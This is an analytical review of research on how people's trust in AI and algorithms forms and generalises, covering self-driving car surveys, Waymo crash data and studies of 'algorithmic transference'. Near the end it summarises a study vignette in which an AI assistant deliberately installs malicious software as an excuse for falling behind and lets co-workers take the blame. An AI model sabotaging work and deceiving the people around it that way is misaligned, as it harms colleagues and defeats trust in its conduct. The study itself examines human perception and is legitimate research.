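*Not all AI is created equal* pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44% of the time. But the average is a poor guide to how people will rate any particular algorithm, because the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong preference for humans (−1.20) to a strong preference for AI (0.78).

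*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, examined why these preferences vary. It found that people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). This could explain why people accept a formula's forecast of airline traffic but want a doctor to choose their treatment. However, in one version of the analysis, 80% of new results would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67 even when both conditions held, so some would still show a preference for humans.

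The meta-analyses differ on robots. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a body, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that the preference for AI, where it occurred, was stronger for robots than for algorithms. The findings on attitudes and behaviour are more consistent. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, another meta-analysis found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only had to judge it.

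Reluctance to accept AI may also be fading. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that the reluctance was small and decreasing. This may be because people became used to AI, but the systems also improved over the same years and researchers changed the tasks they studied.

These averages provide little evidence about tracking or carry-over. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists the other influences tested, including the type of AI, the study design and the country's internet use, but not people's experience with other systems or whether they had watched the AI perform. The "capability" in the paper's main result is what people believe AI can do at a kind of task, which may differ from what they have seen a particular system do. Individual experiments provide better evidence on both tracking and carry-over.

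### From general beliefs to a system's own record

Before people see an algorithm's results, they can judge it only by its description and their general beliefs about algorithms. In Logg's first three experiments, the advice was the same and only its stated source differed, so general beliefs about algorithms and people must account for the whole difference of 12 to 16 points.

There is less evidence about where those beliefs come from. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud et al.) surveyed 327 people and found that those more familiar with algorithms trusted them more. Familiarity may create trust, but people who already trust algorithms may also use them more and so become more familiar with them.

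*Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) offers a hint that early experience with algorithms carries over into later decisions about using them. Each person played four investment games, two with human fund managers and two with algorithms that earned almost identical returns. In each of 24 rounds, people predicted the fund's return and decided whether to invest. Those whose first manager was an algorithm were later more willing to invest with algorithms. The experiment varied whether the first manager was a human or an algorithm, but not how well it performed, so it can't show how a history of unreliable software would affect trust.

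General beliefs lose influence quickly once people see results. In Dietvorst's student task, people who watched the model make 15 forecasts moved 64% of the way from the initial expectation to the model's true success rate. In the airline task, people moved 62% of the way after ten forecasts. In the Beta-Binomial formula, a prior with a weight of about six to nine forecasts would produce these shifts. People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own moved almost as far in the airline task, but only about a third of the way in the student task. These figures come from comparing group averages, and individuals may have updated very differently.

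Such changes in belief do not always change people's choices. In four experiments published in 2024, people trusted an algorithm more, relative to a human expert, after they received explanations or learned how the two compared in performance. Their trust fell when they learned of the algorithm's shortcomings, and it could recover. Yet few people switched their preference between the algorithm and the human for everyday tasks such as driving a car.

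Fenneman and colleagues' investment games suggest a reason. People differed both in how well they expected an algorithm to perform and in how well they needed it to perform before they would invest. The two were unrelated, so someone could expect good returns from an algorithm and still demand more of it than of a human. Suppose a person will let a car drive itself only if their trust in it reaches 80 out of 100. If good results raise their trust from 40 to 70, a survey will clearly show the increase, but the person will still want to drive.

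## 2016–2026: trust in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a test of these ideas outside the laboratory. They carry passengers on public roads, and at least one company publishes detailed crash figures. But in February 2026, only 5% of American adults said they had ridden in one. Everyone else has to base their opinion on the news, what other people tell them, and what they already think of cars and computers.

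Fully self-driving cars, mainly robotaxis such as Waymo's, need nobody to watch the road. Many ordinary cars have driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while a human driver supervises. Not everyone knows the difference. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* describes a poll in which 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision.

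### Fear before and after the crashes of 2018

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. In its first survey, three in four said they would be afraid to ride in one, according to Automotive Fleet. The answers were much the same in Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). News reports word the question slightly differently from year to year, so the table includes their wording.

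| Survey | What drivers feared | Afraid | Would trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Riding in a self-driving car | 75% | – |
| Early 2017 | Riding in a fully autonomous vehicle | About 75% | 19% |
| Late 2017 | Riding in a fully self-driving vehicle | 63% | – |
| Spring 2018 | Riding in a fully self-driving vehicle | 73% | – |
| 2022 | Fully self-driving cars | 55% | 15% |
| 2023 | Fully self-driving cars | 68% | 9% |
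| 2024 | Riding in a self-driving vehicle | 66% | 9% |
| January 2025 | Riding in a self-driving vehicle | 61% | 13% |

By the end of 2017, U.S. drivers seemed to be growing more comfortable with self-driving cars. Korosec (2018) reported in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle than a year before. Then, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot. Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 63% to 73%, roughly its level in early 2017. If each survey reached about 1,000 drivers, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four points, so the rise was probably real.

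AAA's figures up to 2018 are hard to compare with those from 2022 onwards. Only 4% of drivers were unsure in early 2017, compared with 26% in 2025, a jump large enough to suggest that AAA changed how it offered "unsure" as an answer. With more drivers unsure, the shares who feared and who trusted self-driving cars were both lower in 2025 than in 2017, so drivers seem calmer if one compares the fear figures but warier if one compares the trust figures.

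The biggest change since then was a 13-point rise in fear between 2022 and 2023, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. The recovery since 2023 is less certain. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that fear fell from 66% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that trust rose from 9% to 13%. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 poll. If the 2024 poll was about as precise, chance could explain the whole fall in fear and nearly all of the rise in trust.

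The research firm JD Power found a similar dip with different questions. Its Mobility Confidence Index scores people's comfort with self-driving vehicles and their interest in buying one on a 100-point scale. The index fell from 42 in 2021 to 37 in 2023. JD Power (2023) attributed people's unease partly to poor knowledge of the technology and partly to news coverage of robotaxi failures. The firm did not test that explanation, but the AAA figures for 2018 make it plausible.

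The AAA Foundation has the most consistent record, having asked a set of identical questions every summer from 2019 to 2025. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over those years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. However, the analysis covered only drivers who were somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. In 2019 that group may have consisted mostly of enthusiasts, and if more sceptical people joined it as the technology became better known, average comfort could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

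### Robotaxis and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes per million miles in which anyone was injured, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The difference was larger for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

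Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by city and type of crash. It had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% rarer, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% rarer and made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but its crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, so other researchers can check them. The human figures are less certain because many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

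The count of serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report. Even with ten more, its cars would have had 78% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Some safety advocates nonetheless consider Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. The figures also cover only one company's cars, mostly in five urban areas, and the human benchmark excludes freeways.

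### Why trust barely moved

The table shows recent trust figures alongside Waymo's record. The news site techyes (2023) reported the first row of crash figures when Waymo had driven only 7.13 million driverless miles. Waymo published the 2025 crash figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA: drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle | 9% | 9% | 13% | – |
| JD Power: confidence index | 37 | 39 | – | 39 |
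| Waymo: injury crashes avoided, compared with human drivers | 85% | – | 82% | 82% |
| Waymo: driverless miles behind that figure | 7 million | – | 170 million | 271 million |

Trust stayed flat, but Waymo's advantage over human drivers was already large in 2023 and has not grown much since. Its advantage in serious crashes did grow. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles put it at 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, and it has since reached 95%. But these crashes are so rare that six more would bring the figure back to about 84%. The main change was a 38-fold increase in the amount of evidence. Flat trust therefore doesn't prove that people ignore changes in reliability, because there was little change for them to notice.

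The level of trust is harder to reconcile with the cars' safety record. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered self-driving cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. Yet in Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had about a third as many injury crashes as human drivers and no serious ones over 67 million miles. The researchers could not tell whether residents distrusted the cars themselves or the way other drivers would react to them.

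However, 23% of the same residents thought driverless rides were safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver, and the gap was larger among women. The residents' distrust was specific to crashes, so it was not simply a dislike of the technology.

Few people are likely to have studied Waymo's crash rates, and learning what a self-driving car is did not make much difference to their trust. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners and found that 58% could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024, while the confidence index stayed at 39.

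People are more likely to hear about individual crashes than about crash rates, and crashes become more frequent as the fleet grows, even if the rate stays the same. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they have almost three a week, whereas human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. Journalists can report on those three crashes, but the 12 that were avoided don't make the news. Someone who follows the news could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the cars are getting more dangerous.

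Even people who know the safety record may not think it applies to them. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that many people believe they drive better than average, which makes them slower to accept self-driving cars. The same comparison between trust and self-confidence governed people's use of automation in the milk plant. Some drivers are better than average, but they would need to have fewer than one-fifth of the average number of injury crashes to beat Waymo's rate. Slotkin's argument applies better to private cars than to robotaxis, because a taxi passenger would not be driving anyway.

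People care about more than reliability. A March 2026 poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked people to choose between a human-driven taxi and a "100 percent safe" robotaxi. techyes reports that 56% chose the human driver and 12% the robotaxi. When the robotaxi was also $5 cheaper, its share rose to only 19%. The poll had 2,081 respondents, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

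If those people had accepted the premise, safety could not explain their choice. But some probably did not believe that any car could be perfectly safe, so the poll can't show how they would respond to a safety record they found convincing. Others may have wanted someone to talk to, or to keep drivers in work. *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (YouGov, November 2026) found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. They feared job losses most, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). A lower crash rate would not address that concern.

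YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars but tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven cars one day. Questions about comfort, which most surveys include, therefore measure something broader than trust in a car's reliability.

### Riders and everyone else

In two large American surveys from early 2026, people who had ridden in a self-driving car felt much more comfortable about it than people who had not. Bishop (2026) reports the Pew Research Center's results in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, and Batur and Pendyala report those of the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey in *America meets the self-driving car*.

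| | Pew | Transportation Heartbeat of America |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 5,119 | 8,567 |
| Have ridden in a self-driving car | 5% | 7% |
| Answers counted as comfortable | "Extremely" or "very" | "Very" or "somewhat" |
| Riders who would feel comfortable | 40% | 72% |
| Others who would feel comfortable | 5% | 21% |

The surveys' percentages differ partly because Pew used a stricter standard for comfort. The second survey also asked specifically about riding alone. Fewer people said they would be comfortable sharing the ride with strangers (16% of all adults) than riding alone (25%), a difference that has more to do with the strangers than with the car.

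Estimates of how many people have ridden in a self-driving car vary too. A Gallup poll found that about one American in ten had, according to Gizmodo. Some of the difference may come from people who count trips in cars with driver assistance. Pew Research Center (2026) tried to exclude such trips by asking about "a car that drives itself without a driver".

Riders in the Transportation Heartbeat survey were also about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But they were just as likely as non-riders to want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and to want to be able to take over a self-driving car if something went wrong. Three-quarters of all adults wanted each of these.

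People can reasonably feel comfortable riding in self-driving cars and still want oversight of them, because a few good rides are little evidence of how often rare crashes happen. Comfort with a system is therefore a poor guide to whether people want to give up oversight of it. If a city found that its residents were happy to ride in robotaxis, it could not assume that they wanted it to stop supervising the companies.

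### Whether riding creates trust

JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a self-driving car, 56 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The 2026 surveys found similar gaps. Riding may turn sceptics into advocates, as the title suggests, but the gap could also arise from self-selection, because sceptics seldom get into robotaxis.

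Self-selection could produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders in the Transportation Heartbeat survey. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 247 already feel comfortable about self-driving cars. About one in five of them takes a ride, compared with about one in 38 of the others, and nobody's opinion changes afterwards. About 70% of the riders would then be comfortable, compared with about 21% of the non-riders.

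| | Take a ride | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Already comfortable | 50 | 197 |
| Not comfortable | 20 | 733 |
| Share who are comfortable | 71% | 21% |

These are almost exactly the percentages in the survey. The example requires comfortable people to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride, which is plausible given how much ridership varied between groups. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 65, and those with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with some college education. Younger and better-educated people are also generally more comfortable with the cars. Batur and Pendyala call riding the strongest predictor of comfort. But comparing people of the same age and education would not solve the problem, because two otherwise similar people can differ in how they felt about the cars beforehand.

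In a 2026 poll described by InsideEVs, 69% of women outside Waymo's service areas said self-driving technology worried them more than the risk of harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 56% of women inside those areas. Self-selection is less of a problem here than in comparisons of riders with non-riders, because people have less choice about where they live than about whether they ride. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured some of the women inside the service areas. But Waymo chose which cities to enter, and women in those cities may have felt differently about technology or taxi drivers before robotaxis arrived.

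The national figures also can't show whether riding makes people more comfortable, because only 7% of adults have ridden and even a large effect on them would barely change the average. If riding accounted for the full 51-point gap in comfort, it would raise the national average by less than 4 points, about as much as the AAA trust figure rose between 2024 and 2025.

A better test measures the same people's trust before and after a ride. Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, did this in a simulator with 48 people from around San Jose, California. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset on a moving platform and rode in two automated vehicles, a car and a small one-person vehicle that travels on the sidewalk. Half began with the car and half with the sidewalk vehicle, then switched after a three-hour break. They rated their trust after a briefing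 and again after each drive.

Hunter and colleagues matched a self-driving car's driving style to each person's preference, cautious or assertive, and found that trust rose during the first session. Among people who preferred cautious driving, all five aspects of trust were higher after the first drive than after the briefing, and then changed little. Among those who preferred assertive driving, belief in the car's reliability kept rising as the car handled harder situations, such as people stepping into the road. One participant said that their trust grew after seeing the car handle complex situations.

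Self-selection can't explain this increase, because the same people gave both ratings. But much of it came after a practice drive through empty streets, before the vehicle had encountered any pedestrians or other cars. People may have got used to the headset and the motion, or found the experience less alarming than they expected. The study had no comparison group that rated its trust repeatedly without riding, so it can't separate these effects from what people learned about the vehicle's competence.

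The simulation also favored trust. The vehicles never crashed, nobody could get hurt, and the "automation" was a recording of a researcher driving the routes. The experiment shows that an uneventful simulated ride can raise trust among volunteers. To learn how much real rides affect trust, researchers would have to offer free robotaxi trips to a random half of a group that includes reluctant people, then compare the two halves months later.

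### What people bring from other machines

In Pew's survey, about 70% of the people who would feel extremely or very comfortable with self-driving cars had never ridden in one, because non-riders far outnumber riders. Their opinion must come from something else, and experience with cars, driver assistance and other AI are obvious candidates.

In *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 people to test whether trust transfer theory applies to self-driving cars. A self-driving car combines two technologies that people may already know, cars and AI, so their trust in both could carry over to it. As the theory predicts, people who trusted vehicles and AI more also tended to trust the combined technology more, and the same applied to the companies behind them. But as in the banking-chatbot study, some people may simply give high ratings to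 everything, which could produce the same pattern.

The balance between the two sources may depend on how much the car does on its own. Renner, Lins and colleagues interviewed 25 vehicle users in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Convergence and its Moderating Effect on Multi-Source Trust Transfer*. Most were young, and 88% used driver assistance. The interviews suggested that people draw more on their trust in whichever technology seems to be in control, which is mainly the car and its driver with lane-keeping assistance and the AI in a robotaxi.

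If this is right, bad experiences with other AI should matter more as cars become more automated. Someone whose cars have always been dependable but whose voice assistant constantly mishears them might happily use lane-keeping assistance and still refuse a robotaxi. In the equation with two coefficients, c for other AI would rise with automation, and c for ordinary cars would fall. This remains a hypothesis, because the interviews lasted only about 15 minutes each and did not measure effects.

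Experience with driver assistance should carry over to self-driving cars especially strongly, because driver assistance does part of the same job. In AAA's first survey, drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely than others to trust the technology. This is a relative difference, so if 20% of other drivers trusted it, 35% of those with the features did. AAA concluded that gradual experience with the features could ease people's fears of self-driving cars. But "the technology" seems to mean the features themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about trust in a car that drives itself. People who already trust such features are also more likely to buy a car that has them, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

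The AAA Foundation's trends also cast doubt on whether good experience with driver assistance carries over strongly to robotaxis. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers came to trust driver assistance more and had fewer concerns about it, yet grew less comfortable with robotaxis. If the carryover were strong, comfort with both should have risen. Perhaps good experience did carry over, but news of crashes outweighed it. Or perhaps drivers who are satisfied with assistance see less need for a car that takes over completely.

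People also don't seem to have one general level of trust that they apply to all machines. Comfort with automated trains has risen, for example. But in a 2024 survey of 29 countries, an average of 57% of adults felt uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car, and about half felt uncomfortable about having a robot operate on them (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*). Americans were more worried than average about the cars but close to average on the surgery. Years of using computers that crash might make people wary of all these machines, but they can't by themselves explain why the same public reacts differently to each.

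The San Jose simulator study comes closest to an experiment on whether trust carries over from one vehicle to another, because some people rode in the car before the sidewalk vehicle and others did not. Of the 24 who started with the car, 13 later said their trust had carried over to the sidewalk vehicle and 4 said it hadn't. The other 7 did not address the question or left no usable recording. One of the four felt that the vehicles did "two completely different tasks", and another pointed out that people on a sidewalk move less predictably than traffic.

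The ratings support a narrower conclusion, since people who had already ridden in the car did not trust the sidewalk vehicle itself significantly more than people who began with it. The only significant difference was in trust in the developers' intentions, and only among those who preferred cautious driving (an average of 6.6 after the briefing, compared with 5.7). That comparison involved 6 people who had ridden in the car and 12 who had not, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hunter and colleagues also made about 40 such comparisons, enough to produce a couple of significant results by chance.

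Still, the difference fits the comments of two participants, who expected the sidewalk vehicle to work well because they assumed that the same developers had made it. Stewart's theory describes this kind of perceived connection. People may therefore carry over their opinion of a company more readily than their opinion of a type of machine.

### When another company's car crashes

A company's reputation can suffer in the same way. In August 2025, about half of Americans thought Tesla's "full self-driving" technology should be illegal, and about a third said it made them less likely to buy a Tesla (Molla, 2025, *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*). Some of that third would therefore reject a car because of a feature they could leave switched off. But the survey relied on people to explain their own reluctance, and some who dislike Tesla for other reasons may have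 blamed the technology.

A worse opinion of a brand need not mean fewer customers. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 the public's impression of Waymo declined while more people considered using it. These could be different people, since expansion into new cities gives some residents their first chance to use the service and others their first reason to complain.

It is less clear whether one company's crash lowers trust in the others. The ten-point rise in fear in 2018 suggests it may, because AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general and the two fatal crashes involved only Uber and Tesla. But drivers may have reported more fear because they were thinking mainly of those two companies. To separate the two reactions, researchers would have to ask about each company by name, before and after a rival's crash.

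If trust in Waymo did fall that spring, the Uber crash was a better reason for it than the Autopilot crash. Uber's test car was designed to do the same job as Waymo's, and both might have shared any weakness in detecting pedestrians. Autopilot depends on a human driver to supervise it, so a death while it was switched on was much weaker evidence about another company's robotaxi. Drivers who thought Autopilot needed no supervision would have had no reason to treat the two crashes differently.

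## 2022–2024: when one AI's failure is held against all AI

Testing whether one company's crash lowers trust in its rivals requires telling people about one system's failure and asking them about a different system. Longoni, Cian and Kyung did this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2022), using algorithms that government agencies use to calculate benefits and detect fraud. Some people read about an error by one state's algorithm and then judged another state's algorithm. Others read the same story with a human employee making the error, then judged an employee elsewhere.

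People thought the second algorithm was more likely to fail than the second employee. Longoni and colleagues use the term algorithmic transference for this tendency to generalise more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. Unlike algorithm aversion, it concerns systems other than the one that erred. It is closer to system-wide trust, but the systems belong to different organisations and may have little in common besides being algorithms.

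### Errors in other states

In Study 1a, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016, the state used an algorithm to recalculate her hours, which cut them to 32 without explanation. In half the copies, "a person" made the cut instead of the algorithm. Readers then rated how likely an algorithm or a person working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

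The same pattern appeared in 12 of the studies, as the table shows. Studies 3, 5 and 7 also had other groups, which the table leaves out.

| Study | Error in the story | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| 1b | Social security | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
| 1c | Fraud checks | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
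| 3 | Unemployment benefits | 403 | 5.28 | 4.39 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Social security | 400 | 4.69 | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Disability benefits | 304 | 5.39 | 4.60 | 0.79 |
| 6a | Disability benefits | 299 | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 6b | Aid to poor families | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| 6c | Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.92 |
| 7 | Unemployment benefits | 299 | 5.14 | 4.46 | 0.68 |
| 8 | Child-abuse monitoring | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.97 |

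A thirteenth study repeated the first with residents of the state in the story and got the same result. The researchers registered all 13 studies in advance, and 3,724 people took part in total.

The effect is modest but consistent. Studies 1b and 6a used samples that matched the US population, and both found a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen rating of the algorithm would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the person about 60% of the time. In Study 8, which had the largest effect, the figure was about 76%.

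A more serious problem is that none of the studies had a comparison group that read about no failure. If people who had read nothing would have given Kentucky's algorithm 4.6 and its employee 4.1, for example, then the story raised both ratings by about 0.7. In that case people generalised the two failures equally, and the whole gap between the ratings reflects what they already thought of algorithms.

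In Studies 2, 3 and 5, Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefits calculations are inaccurate on average. The gap did not shrink. But that figure covered all calculations together, so people could still believe that algorithms make more than their share of the errors.

### Why algorithms seem alike

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap with a finding from social psychology that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. If algorithms seem much the same, a fault in one suggests faults in others, whereas one official's carelessness suggests little about other officials.

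In Study 2, participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or people, doing this work around the country were to one another. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a mediation analysis, an estimated 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure, or about 70%, was associated with this perceived similarity. The remaining 0.19 points could have been due to chance.

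The analysis also tested whether people excuse human errors because they blame outside causes, such as a bad day. This explained none of the gap. However, participants rated similarity after they had predicted the second failure. Someone who has just said that Arkansas's algorithm will probably fail like Michigan's may justify that prediction by calling the two similar.

Study 3 avoided this problem by changing how alike participants believed the algorithms or people were. Half of its participants read that states hire different contractors to train their algorithms, which therefore "share very few similarities". This lowered the second algorithm's average rating from 5.28 to 4.64. The new rating is described in the paper's text as higher, but the reported averages show a fall. A similar note about people barely changed the second person's rating, which was 4.39 without the note and 4.45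 with it. With these notes, the difference between the ratings of the second algorithm and the second person was no longer significant.

This result also partly makes up for the missing comparison group. If people thought that algorithms were bad at calculating benefits, learning that the algorithms differed should not have reassured them, so at least part of their pessimism must have come from the story. But participants also read in the note that these algorithms would be hard to put in one group, just before they had to decide whether to do so. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

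In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues also found that people generalise AI errors more than human ones. They attribute the difference to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. Dietvorst's participants held a similar belief about a statistical model. This belief explains why people expect the same system to fail again. To expect other systems to fail too, people must also think that those systems have the same faults, so the two beliefs may work together.

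### Technical knowledge and discomfort

The gap was about as large among people with technical training or experience as among the general public. It was 0.52 in Study 1c, whose participants had trained or worked in computing or high technology. Everyone in Study 2 took a 16-question multiple-choice test about AI and algorithms. They averaged about 10 correct answers, when guessing would give about 5, and higher scorers showed the same gap as lower scorers.

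Such knowledge might not help, because a software engineer may understand how algorithms work and still not know whether Michigan and Arkansas bought theirs from the same company. The test also left out everyday experience with AI such as Siri and Alexa, as Longoni and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether people who have used many AI systems, good and bad, generalise less.

Study 4 is more relevant to how bad software affects trust. Before reading about the failure, 400 people rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5 to measure their discomfort with new technology. One statement was "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time". The more uncomfortable people were, the larger the gap between their ratings of the algorithm and the human employee. The gap was significant only among people with discomfort scores above 3.17; the average was 3.41. Discomfort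 did not significantly affect ratings of the human employee.

Years of using programs that crash could produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. The statements also covered health risks and spying by governments and companies. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that people who are uncomfortable with technology would have expected the second algorithm to fail whatever they had just read.

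### Human oversight and applications for benefits

In Study 5, some participants read that Ohio's algorithm would make only a first calculation and a person would make the final decision. They rated the chance of a wrong decision at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates transference.

A simpler explanation may be that people still expected Ohio's algorithm to make mistakes but thought the official would correct them. Either way, the study shows that oversight reassures the public. It provides no evidence that the official would catch the errors, because Ohio's system was imaginary.

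In three more studies, people rated how likely they would be to apply for help if they needed it and their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to handle claims. On average, those who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply than those who had read about a person's failure. On a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), the averages were 3.15 versus 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 versus 2.93 for aid to poor families, and 4.36 versus 3.56 for consumer protection.

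In the mediation analyses, the expectation of errors accounted for only 24% to 30% of this reluctance. The rest may come from a dislike of having a machine decide one's case, which greater accuracy would not remove. Respondents were also answering about a hypothetical need, and someone who cannot pay the rent may apply anyway.

Study 8 was about a police department that monitored for child abuse. Trust in a department that used an algorithm averaged 2.52 out of 7 after another department's algorithm had failed, compared with 4.02 in the human version. Again, some people may not want an algorithm to do this job, whatever happened elsewhere.

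Study 7 added a group who read about one company's failure and then judged a different company. They rated the second company's chance of failing at 4.21, about the same as the rating for a second person and well below the 5.14 for a second algorithm. Participants assumed that people made the decisions at these companies. If the same applies to self-driving cars, a crash that the public blames on AI should hurt rival companies more than one it blames on careless managers.

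### Using other algorithms and judging their morals

All these ratings measure what people believe or intend rather than what they do. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) came closer to measuring reliance in *One Bad Apple*. They used a survey-based experiment with several tasks to study whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid other, unrelated algorithms. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the tasks included forecasting and sorting items into categories, and one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use the others.

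Richardson and colleagues propose that this happens through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly the belief that a person and an AI can do well together. If they are right, people may lose confidence in working with any algorithm even if they don't think all algorithms are alike, and telling them that the algorithms come from different contractors might not restore that confidence. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from one short conference paper and being willing to use an algorithm is not quite the same as using it.

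Deliberate wrongdoing by an AI can also affect people's opinion of other AIs. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked people to read about an assistant, either human or AI, at a company with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and co-workers get the blame for the damage. In the other, it installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong.

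People then rated from 1 to 7 how likely other assistants were to do things such as break the law. In the first study, about 720 people rated chatbot assistants or human assistants. In the second, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 people rated AIs and humans in general.

| Group that people judged | After the ordinary story | After the malicious story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
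| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

Unlike the benefits studies, these studies included an ordinary story for comparison, and they show that people do generalise from one AI to others. It is less clear whether people do so more than with humans. In the first study, the change for AIs did not differ significantly from the change for humans (p = 0.07). This is the closest result here to a failed replication, and Manoli and colleagues say it is in tension with the benefits studies. But the difference was in the expected direction, and the story was about sabotage, not miscalculation.

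The second study found a clear difference between AIs and humans. But it made three changes from the first study at once: the assistant's name, the breadth of the group and the number of groups each person rated. We therefore can't tell which change mattered. The researchers excluded about 18% of the people recruited for the two studies because they failed a check that asked whether the assistant was human or an AI.

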